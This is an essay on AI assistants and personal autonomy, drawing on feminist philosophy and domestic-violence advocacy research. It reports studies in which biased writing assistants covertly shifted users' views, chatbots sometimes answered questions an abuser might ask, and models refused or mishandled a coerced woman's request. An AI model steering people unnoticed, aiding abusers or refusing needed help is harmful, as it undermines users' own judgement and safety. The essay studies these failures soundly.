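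Upbringing can develop some of these skills and stunt others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Western cultures encourage women to be emotionally perceptive, which is likely to help with self-discovery but hinder self-definition and self-direction. The opposite is likely for men. So a woman may know how she feels about her marriage but have little practice in deciding what to do about it. A man may pursue a career with determination and never ask whether he likes the work. Many people won't fit these broad generalisations.

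Meyers also distinguishes episodic autonomy, the capacity to decide in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the capacity to decide major questions such as whether to have children. She thinks an oppressive upbringing mainly damages programmatic autonomy. A girl who learns that marriage matters more than a career may reason very well about everything else but never treat a career as a real possibility. An assistant that helps her compare washing machines gives her practice only in the kind of decision she already makes well.

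On this account, procedural theorists can check whether Benson's student is able to imagine living differently, which is better than telling her to keep thinking until she cancels her salon appointment. If she can imagine it and still goes to the salon, Meyers has to accept that the decision is hers. Benson thinks Meyers's theory has some "weak normative substance" because it says people need self-respect to develop these skills, but it doesn't restrict what a competent person may choose.

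### Education about genital cutting

Meyers (2000), in *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, applies her theory to genital cutting, a practice that many people think no woman could freely accept. Drawing on feminist studies, she argues that many women exercise effective agency over it, whether they go along with it or resist it. Some women conclude that tradition, or marriage and children, matter more than bodily integrity. Meyers doesn't think we can say that such women never decide autonomously.

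But she also warns that theories like hers shouldn't overlook that a "well-integrated and smoothly functioning self" may need a drastic overhaul. She therefore supports education programmes that give women practice in reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her descriptions of three. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to take their own experience seriously. Another asked them to empathise with women who had become infected, and with the families of women and girls who had died. The third invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to other cultures. Presumably some of those cultures don't practise cutting, so a woman could see that she might give it up and keep her faith.

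Besides explaining the medical risks of cutting, the three programmes ask a woman to consider what the risks and the practice mean to her, which she may never have done even if she knows all the facts. None of them tells her what to conclude. This makes success hard to define, since a programme could reduce the number of girls who are cut without making their mothers any better at deciding, or the reverse.

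### A conversation that uses all three skills

An assistant could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose Dora has kept her name on the account but still lets her husband manage the money. She asks an assistant to help her write a message asking him for the train fare to visit her sister, and mentions that she has been putting it off for a week. The assistant writes the message, then asks whether she would like to talk about why she put it off, and she says yes.

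The assistant starts with self-discovery and asks Dora what went through her mind during the week. She says she kept rehearsing excuses, which is odd, because her husband always says yes. The assistant asks whether she feels the need to do this when she asks him for other things, and leaves it to her to work out what it means. She says it happens only with money.

To help with self-definition, the assistant asks Dora to think of a wife she admires and how that woman handled money. Dora describes an aunt who let her husband run the household but kept some cash of her own in a tin, and says nobody thought the aunt disloyal. Dora decides she wants to keep trusting her own husband with the money, but doesn't want to have to justify a train fare.

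Finally, the assistant asks what she could do about this and what might get in the way, which exercises self-direction. She thinks of asking for a fixed sum each month. She expects to back down if he makes a joke of it, so she practises a reply.

Dora supplied all the answers. If the assistant had asked "Doesn't it humiliate you to ask?", it would have supplied an answer for her. If she had said she put the message off because she was busy, the assistant should have wished her a good trip.

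### Questions instead of nudges

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI agents to work in roughly this way. He argues that modern life involves more complicated decisions than people can handle alone, but that if they leave those decisions to AI, they may end up with "autocomplete for life".

He thinks designers will be tempted to rely on nudges, which change what people do without changing their options. For example, an employer can enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out. AI could tailor nudges to each person and apply them to almost any decision. But people would then find it harder to hold anyone to account. If your assistant warns you about sugar and your neighbour's doesn't, the two of you have no shared experience to complain about.

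Koralus models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor. Many students start out believing that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks them about someone who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. The person has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people say he doesn't know the time. If a student changes her mind after considering this case, the new view is her own, no matter who raised the question. The tutor's influence would also pass Colburn's test for covert influence, because finding out where the question came from wouldn't undo its effect.

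The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. She doesn't have to consider them. For example, someone who has stocked her fridge with care can eat whatever she finds there, because she would probably make the same choice after an hour's thought.

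Koralus admits that asking questions isn't enough. In his example, a food delivery app asks a hurried customer whether he has seen what's most popular today. The question makes his judgement worse, because he orders the popular dish out of fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he stopped to think. Koralus therefore requires that the system aim to help people reach judgements that would hold up, and he thinks the system must itself seek the truth to do this.

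The word "appropriate" causes the most trouble for adapted preferences. Koralus wants the system to use sets of questions that communities of truth-seekers have learned to ask, including communities that the user wishes to join. If nobody Dora knows has asked why husbands should handle the money, she may still hold her belief after answering every question on her list. She could join a community that does ask, but only if she has heard of one. The third education programme handles this better because it shows women ways of living they might not have considered.

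Koralus also wants users to control their own systems and to have enough privacy to protect their freedom of thought. Dora could hardly have spoken frankly about the train fare if her husband had been reading her conversations.

Koralus cites a 2024 study as early evidence that such systems are feasible. In the study, dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is encouraging, but someone can drop a conspiracy theory because the AI supplied facts they lacked, without getting any better at questioning the next one.

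### What happens to people's judgement after AI helps them

Other researchers have measured what people can do once they no longer have the AI's help. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez review several of these studies in *Autonomy by Design* (2025). They focus on autonomy within a domain, such as diagnosing patients or managing money, and don't think every loss of it matters. For example, calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this is rarely a problem.

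In a 2024 study by Darvishi and colleagues, students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool, and made concrete, original and relevant suggestions. When the researchers took the tool away, the students wrote shorter, more generic feedback that needed revising more often, so they hadn't learned to give equally good feedback on their own. The study didn't look at long-term effects, so it doesn't show whether the students would have learned more without the tool.

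Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased for or against social media. Their posts, and the views they gave the researchers afterwards, were more likely than a control group's to match the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and only 30% when it didn't. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making errors in line with its bias after the help stopped.

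Both experiments used biased assistants, so they show what an assistant can do, not how often ordinary ones do it. The writing experiment is more worrying for someone like Dora, because she can't check her view of marriage the way a doctor can check a classification against a biopsy. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

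They recommend several design patterns:

- The system warns users when it is likely to be wrong, for instance because a case is unlike anything in its training data.
- The person and the AI do separate tasks, so that the person isn't just correcting the AI's work.
- People regularly practise without the AI, as pilots do without automation.
- The system adds "positive friction", such as a pause that prompts people to reflect.
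- The system adapts to the user's values, so that she doesn't have to adapt to its values.

The most concrete evidence is for giving the person and the AI separate tasks. In one study, consultants solved problems 23% less well when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they did the writing themselves. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI checked the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and took less work. Dora's assistant could similarly ask her to write down what she thinks before it says anything.

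There is less evidence for friction, and Buijsman and colleagues want more research on it. Their last pattern also conflicts with the purpose of friction in cases like Dora's. They propose it partly because language models tend to reflect the values of rich Western countries, which users elsewhere might absorb without noticing. An assistant that adapted to Dora would agree that husbands should handle the money. This would protect her values from the influence of the company that built the assistant, but also make her less likely to question what she learned as a girl.

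### Governing how preferences change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran think AI developers should pay attention to how a user's preferences change over time, as well as whether the assistant satisfies them. In *Constructive Alignment*, they describe a person's situation at time t by the state of the world (x), her preferences (θ) and her beliefs (b). All three depend on what they were before, on what the AI does (a), and on how it presents information or frames the options (m):

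(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the next state depends partly on chance. An AI should improve the person's well-being, but only by taking paths that satisfy five constraints. The AI should keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain. Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much, and she should endorse the path when she looks back from the end of it. The AI also shouldn't increase the factual errors her preferences depend on, or shift her preferences too far.

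For the last constraint, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's preferences with what those preferences would have been under some baseline. They add up the gap at each step, and the total must stay within a budget. Suppose we score Dora's wish for money of her own from 0 to 10. Without the assistant it would stay at 2. With the assistant it rises to 3 in the first month and 4 in the second, then stays there. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 2, so the total after four months is 7, which is within a budget of 10. After two more months the total is 11, which exceeds the budget even if Dora hasn't spoken to the assistant since the second month.

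The formula therefore counts a lasting change as more influence than a brief one of the same size, although teachers usually want their lessons to last. Kanwal and Tran allow for other baselines, and suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education. If a good tutor would also have raised Dora's score to 4 on the same schedule, the gap would be zero every month. So the result depends on the baseline, and someone has to decide what a good tutor would have done. If the baseline were no intervention, an assistant that left Dora exactly as it found her would get a perfect score. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline isn't sufficient when a person's preferences are already developing in a way that reflects discrimination or another structural harm.

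The constraint on inner conflict raises a different problem, because an assistant could satisfy it by helping Friedman's wife at the sink suppress her reluctance, which may be the best evidence she has that something is wrong. Meyers would be more cautious about removing such ambivalence, because she wants a theory of authenticity that leaves room for people whose class, race and gender pull their preferences in different directions.

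Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point. They haven't specified how to measure preferences or set the budgets, and they haven't tested it on an actual assistant.

### Would anyone want such an assistant?

Most people use an assistant because they want something done. A man who asks for a letter to his landlord doesn't want to reflect on his feelings about authority. Koralus can accept this, because he thinks reason requires people only to respond to questions that arise, not to look for them. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't wonder whether she would have more fun at another table.

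But Koralus also wants agents to compete in a marketplace, which could work against his aims. He asks who would pay for an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked. People might be just as reluctant to pay for one that asked why they put off a message to their husband. Competition could then favour assistants that never raise awkward questions, especially among users who have learned not to ask such questions themselves. A company could reduce this problem by limiting the questions to decisions that shape a person's life, and by first asking whether users want them, as Dora's assistant did.

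Other people need opportunities more than they need questions to help them reflect. If men in a woman's community will marry only women who have been cut, and she has no other way to support herself, she may reflect well and still have her daughter cut. Buijsman and colleagues describe a similar problem among American doctors. NarxCare predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor who can tell that the system is wrong may still be afraid to act on her judgement.

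Reflection can also hurt. A woman who discovers that she wants to be an engineer, in a town where nobody will hire her, may become unhappier. The skill still has some worth, since she might move, campaign, or encourage her daughter. But an assistant that asks her to imagine another life should also help her look for a way to reach it.

### Who chooses the questions?

An assistant that trains reflection can't avoid influencing it. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views will affect which questions come up, but he thinks this is harmless because the student can answer them differently. The three genital cutting programmes that Meyers describes were selective in the same way. They asked women to feel the grief of families who had lost a daughter, but not the loneliness of a daughter nobody would marry.

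Wording can also affect what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were the same. They also report that choosing something can make people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People who have rarely asked themselves what they want may well have such preferences, so the users who most need practice at reflecting could be the easiest to steer.

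An assistant still has reason to ask questions, because otherwise people have only the questions their upbringing gave them. It can ask about the drawbacks of each option, including those its makers would rather ignore. It can also teach Dora these questions, so that she can use them without the assistant and add her own.

Researchers could measure how much steering remains by having two teams each build an assistant to help women reflect, one team that thinks wives should have their own money and one that doesn't. They could randomly assign 400 women to the two assistants. If 60% of the women who used the first team's assistant opened their own account and 35% of the other women did, at least part of the 25-point difference would probably come from the assistants rather than the women's own values. A month later, the researchers could ask the women to make an unrelated decision without an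 assistant, and compare how they went about it with how women who had never used one did.

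## What can AI learn from advocates for people who stay with abusive partners?

Someone who lives with a violent partner may need help immediately, before she has decided what she wants from the relationship. Domestic-violence advocates, who work for shelters, hotlines and courts, help people with violent partners every day. Many of these people plan to stay, so advocates have had to learn how to help someone whose decision worries them.

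*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to women under coercive control, opens with a good test case. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that wears down a person's freedom. In the test case, a woman's partner tracks her phone, and she has given up arguing about it. She asks an AI assistant to help her write the letter he wants, in which she takes the blame for resisting and promises to keep sharing her location. We can call her Marta and suppose that she and her partner are married with a young son, and that her visa depends on the marriage.

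### Starting from her own view of the risks

An advocate would begin by asking Marta what she thinks will happen if she gives her husband the letter, and if she doesn't. Jill Davies and Eleanor Lyon set out this approach in the 1990s as victim-defined advocacy, which others call survivor-centred. They ask advocates to consider the danger from a woman's partner and also the other dangers in her life, such as poverty or illness, because he can exploit them. For example, Marta's husband might be able to keep her at home without hitting her, by threatening to have her deported.

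If Marta left, she might escape the tracking but lose her home, her visa and perhaps her son. Leaving might not end the violence either. For *Using a Longitudinal Data Set to Further Our Understanding of the Trajectory*, Sullivan and Bybee (2000) interviewed women three years after they had stayed in a shelter. In the year before the interview, 23 of the women had been assaulted by their original abuser, eight of them after the relationship had ended.

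Once the advocate understands how Marta sees her situation, she adds facts Marta may not know, such as that some countries let abused spouses apply to stay in the country without their partner's support. If Marta says her husband once choked her, the advocate should tell her that this is a warning sign of much worse violence, even if Marta doesn't think it was serious. They then go through Marta's options, including how each would affect her housing, income and son.

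The resulting plan may assume that Marta stays. She could leave copies of her documents with her sister, agree on a code word that means "call the police", and work out which rooms she could escape from during a fight. Davies wrote *Advocacy Beyond Leaving* about planning with people who are still in contact with their partners, and a later guide, *Victim-Defined Advocacy Beyond Leaving* (2019), about strategies for reducing a partner's violence. If Marta later decides to leave, she and the advocate change the plan.

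The advocate doesn't have to decide whether Marta's wish to stay is autonomous, as Friedman thinks it can be. But she checks Marta's information and may tell her she is worried, so she does more than defer. In *Voluntary, Survivor-Centered Advocacy in Domestic Violence Agencies* (2021), 25 women living in shelters and transitional housing described what helped them. Their answers fell under three headings: a safe base for support, access to services and other people, and collaboration.

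### Five steps for a nurse with ten minutes

Many abused women never meet an advocate but do see a nurse or a doctor. The World Health Organization therefore teaches health workers a short protocol called LIVES, which WHO's *Health workers* explains:

1. Listen closely, with empathy and without judging her.
2. Inquire about her needs and concerns.
3. Validate her experience by showing that you understand and believe her.
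4. Enhance her safety by discussing a plan to protect her from further harm.
5. Support her by connecting her to information and services.

None of the five steps involves asking a woman to leave her partner, so a nurse can follow them all with someone who goes home to her husband that afternoon. WHO's *Responding to intimate partner violence and sexual violence against women* (2013) recommends practical care that responds to a woman's concerns "but does not intrude".

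### Does advocacy make women safer?

In Michigan, Cris Sullivan and Deborah Bybee randomly gave an advocate to about half of 278 women who had just left a shelter. The advocates, female students who had trained for a semester, worked with the women four to six hours a week for ten weeks, and each woman chose what they would work on. One woman, Jane, wanted a restraining order, a job, childcare and friends. Her advocate went with her to file the papers, and they called the police every day until the order was in the police computer. The students aimed to "put themselves out of a job" by teaching the women to do such things alone.

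*Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners* (1999) reports that more than twice as many women in the advocacy group as in the control group experienced no violence over two years of follow-up. Sullivan and Bybee estimated that 67% of the effect on violence at two years came through social support alone, as the women had more people to turn to.

At three years, Sullivan and Bybee could interview only 124 women, from the first half of the sample. About 36% of them had suffered physical abuse in the previous six months, with no reliable difference between the groups. The women who had worked with advocates still reported more social support (5.48 against 5.09 on a seven-point scale) and a better quality of life (5.07 against 4.77), though the test of statistical significance was lenient.

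Every woman in the trial had already gone to a shelter, so the results may not apply to someone like Marta, who hasn't. The trial also compared advocacy with no advocacy, so it doesn't show whether letting the woman choose the goals helps. To test that, researchers would have to compare these advocates with others who pressed women to leave.

Later evidence is less encouraging. According to *Advocacy Interventions for Women Who Experience Intimate Partner Violence Show No Effects*, the American evidence registry CrimeSolutions rated advocacy "Promising" for reducing physical abuse in 2015, but later changed the rating to "No Effects" because of a newer analysis by Rivas and colleagues, which pooled several trials. Some of the programmes in that analysis were much shorter than Sullivan and Bybee's, and a single conversation may help less than ten weeks of practical support. This should worry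 people who build AI assistants, because an assistant often has only one conversation with a user.

### What happened when police made the decision

Police can act against an abuser whether or not the victim wants them to. An experiment in Minneapolis, published in 1984, found that suspects arrested for minor domestic assaults were less likely to reoffend over the next six months. Many American states then required police to arrest the suspect whenever they had good reason to believe such an assault had happened. Later experiments gave mixed results. In some cities, arrest reduced further violence by men who had jobs and increased it among men who didn't.

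One of these experiments took place in Milwaukee in 1987 and 1988. When officers found an eligible case, they phoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope to find out whether the officers should arrest or warn the suspect. According to Time, police arrested two thirds of the suspects and warned the rest, and prosecutors charged very few of them.

More than twenty years later, researchers searched death records for the 1,125 victims and found that 91 had died, 70 in the arrest group and 21 in the warning group. The arrest group was about twice as large, so the death rate was about 9.3% in the arrest group and 5.7% in the warning group. Victims were therefore 64% more likely to have died if police had arrested their partners. The increase was 98% among Black victims and 9% among white victims.

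Murder explains almost none of the difference. Only three of the 91 victims were murdered, and the murder rate was the same in both groups. Most died of heart disease and other illnesses. The researchers suggest that the arrests caused lasting stress, but they couldn't check this because they hadn't interviewed the victims after the first six months.

The finding is surprising and should be replicated elsewhere. The researchers weren't testing a prediction, the two groups differed slightly at the start, and the data are compatible with an increase in deaths as small as 2%. We can also learn little from the experiment about overriding a victim's wishes, because the researchers assigned the police response without asking her. Some women in the warning group may have asked the officers to arrest their partners. The results do cast doubt on the assumption that arrest must be good for the victim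 because it punishes the person who hurt her. In *Study Finds Link Between Abuse Victims’ Deaths, Abuser Arrests*, Milwaukee's police chief asked whether the criminal justice system was the best response to less serious domestic assaults.

### Should the law override her?

Some prosecutors also have "no-drop" policies, under which they continue a case even if the victim asks them to stop. The American law professor Leigh Goodmark, who has represented abused women, criticises both these policies and mandatory arrest. She argues that they transfer control of a woman's life from her partner to the state. They are also designed for a standard victim who is helpless and wants to leave, but many women want the violence to stop and the relationship to continue. An arrest can cost a family its income, lead to a deportation, or result in officials taking the children. Police sometimes arrest the woman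 too, if she fought back.

Defenders of these policies reply that police used to walk an abusive husband round the block and call the violence a private matter. If the victim decides whether to press charges, her abuser has a reason to threaten her until she drops them, and she may say she wants to drop them only because she is afraid. They add that assault wrongs the public as well as the victim, and that a man who escapes punishment may go on to hurt his next partner.

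The argument about threats depends on how abusers behave. A man who knows that his wife can't stop the case may have less reason to threaten her, but he can still punish her for calling the police. A woman who knows that any call will lead to an arrest may also decide not to call. The argument about the public is stronger because it doesn't depend on doubting the victim's autonomy. A prosecutor can accept that she sincerely wants to drop the case and still continue it for other people's sake.

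An AI assistant has much less reason than a prosecutor to override Marta. It doesn't have the same duty to the public, has heard only one side of the story, and can't investigate. If it contacted the police without her consent, it couldn't protect her when her husband came home.

### How chatbots answer

Survivors already use chatbots. America's National Domestic Violence Hotline now offers one called Ruth alongside its phone, online chat and text services (Kasper, 2026, *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts*).

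Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested the Ruth chatbot, a similar one called Aimee, and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The questions came from research papers and online forums and concerned partners who use technology to spy on or harass people. Experts rated 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. The two specialised chatbots did no better than the others.

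Many of the chatbots' mistakes would have been sensible advice for someone in a different situation. They recommended a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address, to people who might have had spyware on their phones, which a VPN wouldn't stop. They told people to secure their home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived with them. They most often failed to warn people that collecting evidence could tip off the abuser and that making changes could provoke him. Marta's husband, for example, would know within minutes if she turned off the tracking.

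Prakash and colleagues also showed chatbot answers to 114 survivors. Some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or worried that following them would make the abuse worse. When the researchers asked questions that an abuser might ask, all four chatbots sometimes helped, and the two specialised ones answered about two thirds of the questions.

Companies have since released much stronger models, and the study looked only at single answers, so a current assistant that asked questions first might do better. But the researchers told the general-purpose models to put the victim's safety first, which most users wouldn't think to do.

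Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found a similar gap between sympathy and practical help. It gave six models messages from people in crisis, including a victim of domestic violence. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT always encouraged the person to seek help, but the models gave specific resources, such as a hotline number, much less often.

Nobody yet knows whether such tools make anyone safer. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found that most evaluations cover only technical performance, usability or early feedback. Survivor organisations are starting to run their own tests, and Our Wave is designing one for the four most popular chatbots. The Australian think tank Per Capita, in *AI’s Next Safety Test*, wants AI companies to publish how often people ask their systems about abuse and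 how the systems respond.

### Should the assistant write Marta's letter?

*Same violence, different answer* scored 3,528 responses on two questions: whether the model wrote the letter, and whether it did the protective work that a trained advocate would see as the point of the conversation. These are worth separating because an assistant can do both. The study's introduction describes writing the letter as helping the woman capitulate, and contrasts this with recognising the control and declining. But the letter may be part of how Marta keeps herself safe, because a quiet week would give her time to copy her documents. If the assistant refuses, she may have to face her husband without the letter.

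The letter could also harm her, because her husband might show it to a judge in a custody case as proof that she started their arguments. An assistant that followed the advocates' example would tell her this and offer a version meant to calm him down while admitting as little as possible. She knows better than the assistant whether he would accept it.

The same approach suggests some general rules:

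- Believe her. The assistant should work from her account, without asking for proof or suggesting innocent explanations for what her husband does. This is reasonable because helping her plan does him no harm. If she wanted to report him to his employer, the assistant would need to be more careful about the facts.
- Inform her. It should tell her about risks and options she may not know of, such as the visa rules, and keep its answers short enough to read in a hurry.
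- Keep her options open. It should help her hold on to money, documents and friends, which she will need whether she stays or goes.
- Don't make help depend on leaving. It should help her plan for tonight even if she has said ten times that she loves him.

### Who else might read the conversation?

WHO tells health workers that it isn't safe to ask a woman about violence if she is with her partner, a relative, a friend or a child over two. An assistant can't check who is in the room as a nurse can, and Marta's husband might read the conversation a week later. America's National Network to End Domestic Violence warns visitors to the page offering *Advocacy Beyond Leaving* that "there is always a computer trail".

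The assistant should therefore tell Marta early on that her husband may be able to see what she types, and suggest using a friend's phone or calling a hotline from work. Per Capita wants chatbots to have a quick-exit button that opens a neutral page and clears all traces of the session. This would help, but it wouldn't defeat spyware that records the screen, and a husband who checks her history every night might notice a gap. An assistant that remembers past conversations could also reveal her safety plan by asking about it in a later session when he is at the keyboard.

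### When a child is in danger

Marta can decide which risks to take for herself, but her son can't agree to them. Advocates and nurses therefore limit their promises of confidentiality. Under WHO guidance, health workers explain before asking about violence that they may have to share what they hear to comply with the law or protect a child.

An assistant needs a similar limit, but it can't visit the home or talk to the boy's teacher. If its maker reported families after one conversation, it would sometimes save a child, but it would also send investigators to homes where nothing was wrong and confirm some mothers' fear that asking for help means losing their children. Whatever reporting policy the maker chooses, it should tell users in advance, as a nurse does. The assistant can always tell Marta that her son needs protection whatever she decides about her marriage, and help her contact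 someone who can provide it. If he is in immediate danger, it should urge her to call the emergency services.

### Nobody to go with her

Jane's advocate spent up to sixty hours helping her and went with her to government offices. Jane also made friends with other mothers during that time. An assistant can draft a job application or explain a court form, but if Marta stops writing to it, it won't know whether she is safe or in hospital.

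An AI assistant also can't replace the people in her life, who seem to have mattered most in Sullivan and Bybee's trial. A chatbot that is always available and sympathetic might make her isolation easier to bear, which would suit her husband. It would do more for her by helping her write to the sister she hasn't spoken to since the wedding.

### When she doesn't call it abuse

Advocates usually meet people who have asked for help with abuse. Other people who are abused think of it as ordinary married life, as Vasanti did. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tests whether AI models notice such cases. A user hints at the abuse at five points in a 21-turn conversation, and the hints are stronger in some versions than in others. In the mildest version, her partner isn't keen on her going out without him, and she later says he "likes to keep an eye on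 what i spend". In the strongest, she can hardly spend or decide anything without his approval, and he goes through her phone.

The mild hints are weak evidence of abuse separately but stronger evidence together. Suppose 5% of the users who talk about their partners are living with abuse, and each hint is twice as common among them as among everyone else. One hint raises the probability of abuse from 5% to about 10%, and an assistant that judged each message by itself would never go higher. Five hints multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, from 1:19 to 32:19, which is a probability of about 63%. These numbers are invented, and the real figure would be lower if the hints tend to occur together in relationships that are jealous but not abusive.

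Even at 63%, it would be wrong about more than a third of these users. When a health worker suspects violence that a woman hasn't acknowledged, the WHO advises telling her about services and offering information and another appointment. An assistant could similarly respond without needing the user to accept the word "abuse". It could say that several things she has mentioned, such as having to account for her spending, can make life hard, and ask how she feels about them. If she says it's fine, the assistant could mention confidential helplines for people who want to talk about their relationship, then go back to what she asked for.

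An assistant should respond the same way if the user is a man. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) points out that ideas about masculinity make it especially hard for men to seek help, so a man may be even less likely to say his wife is abusing him.
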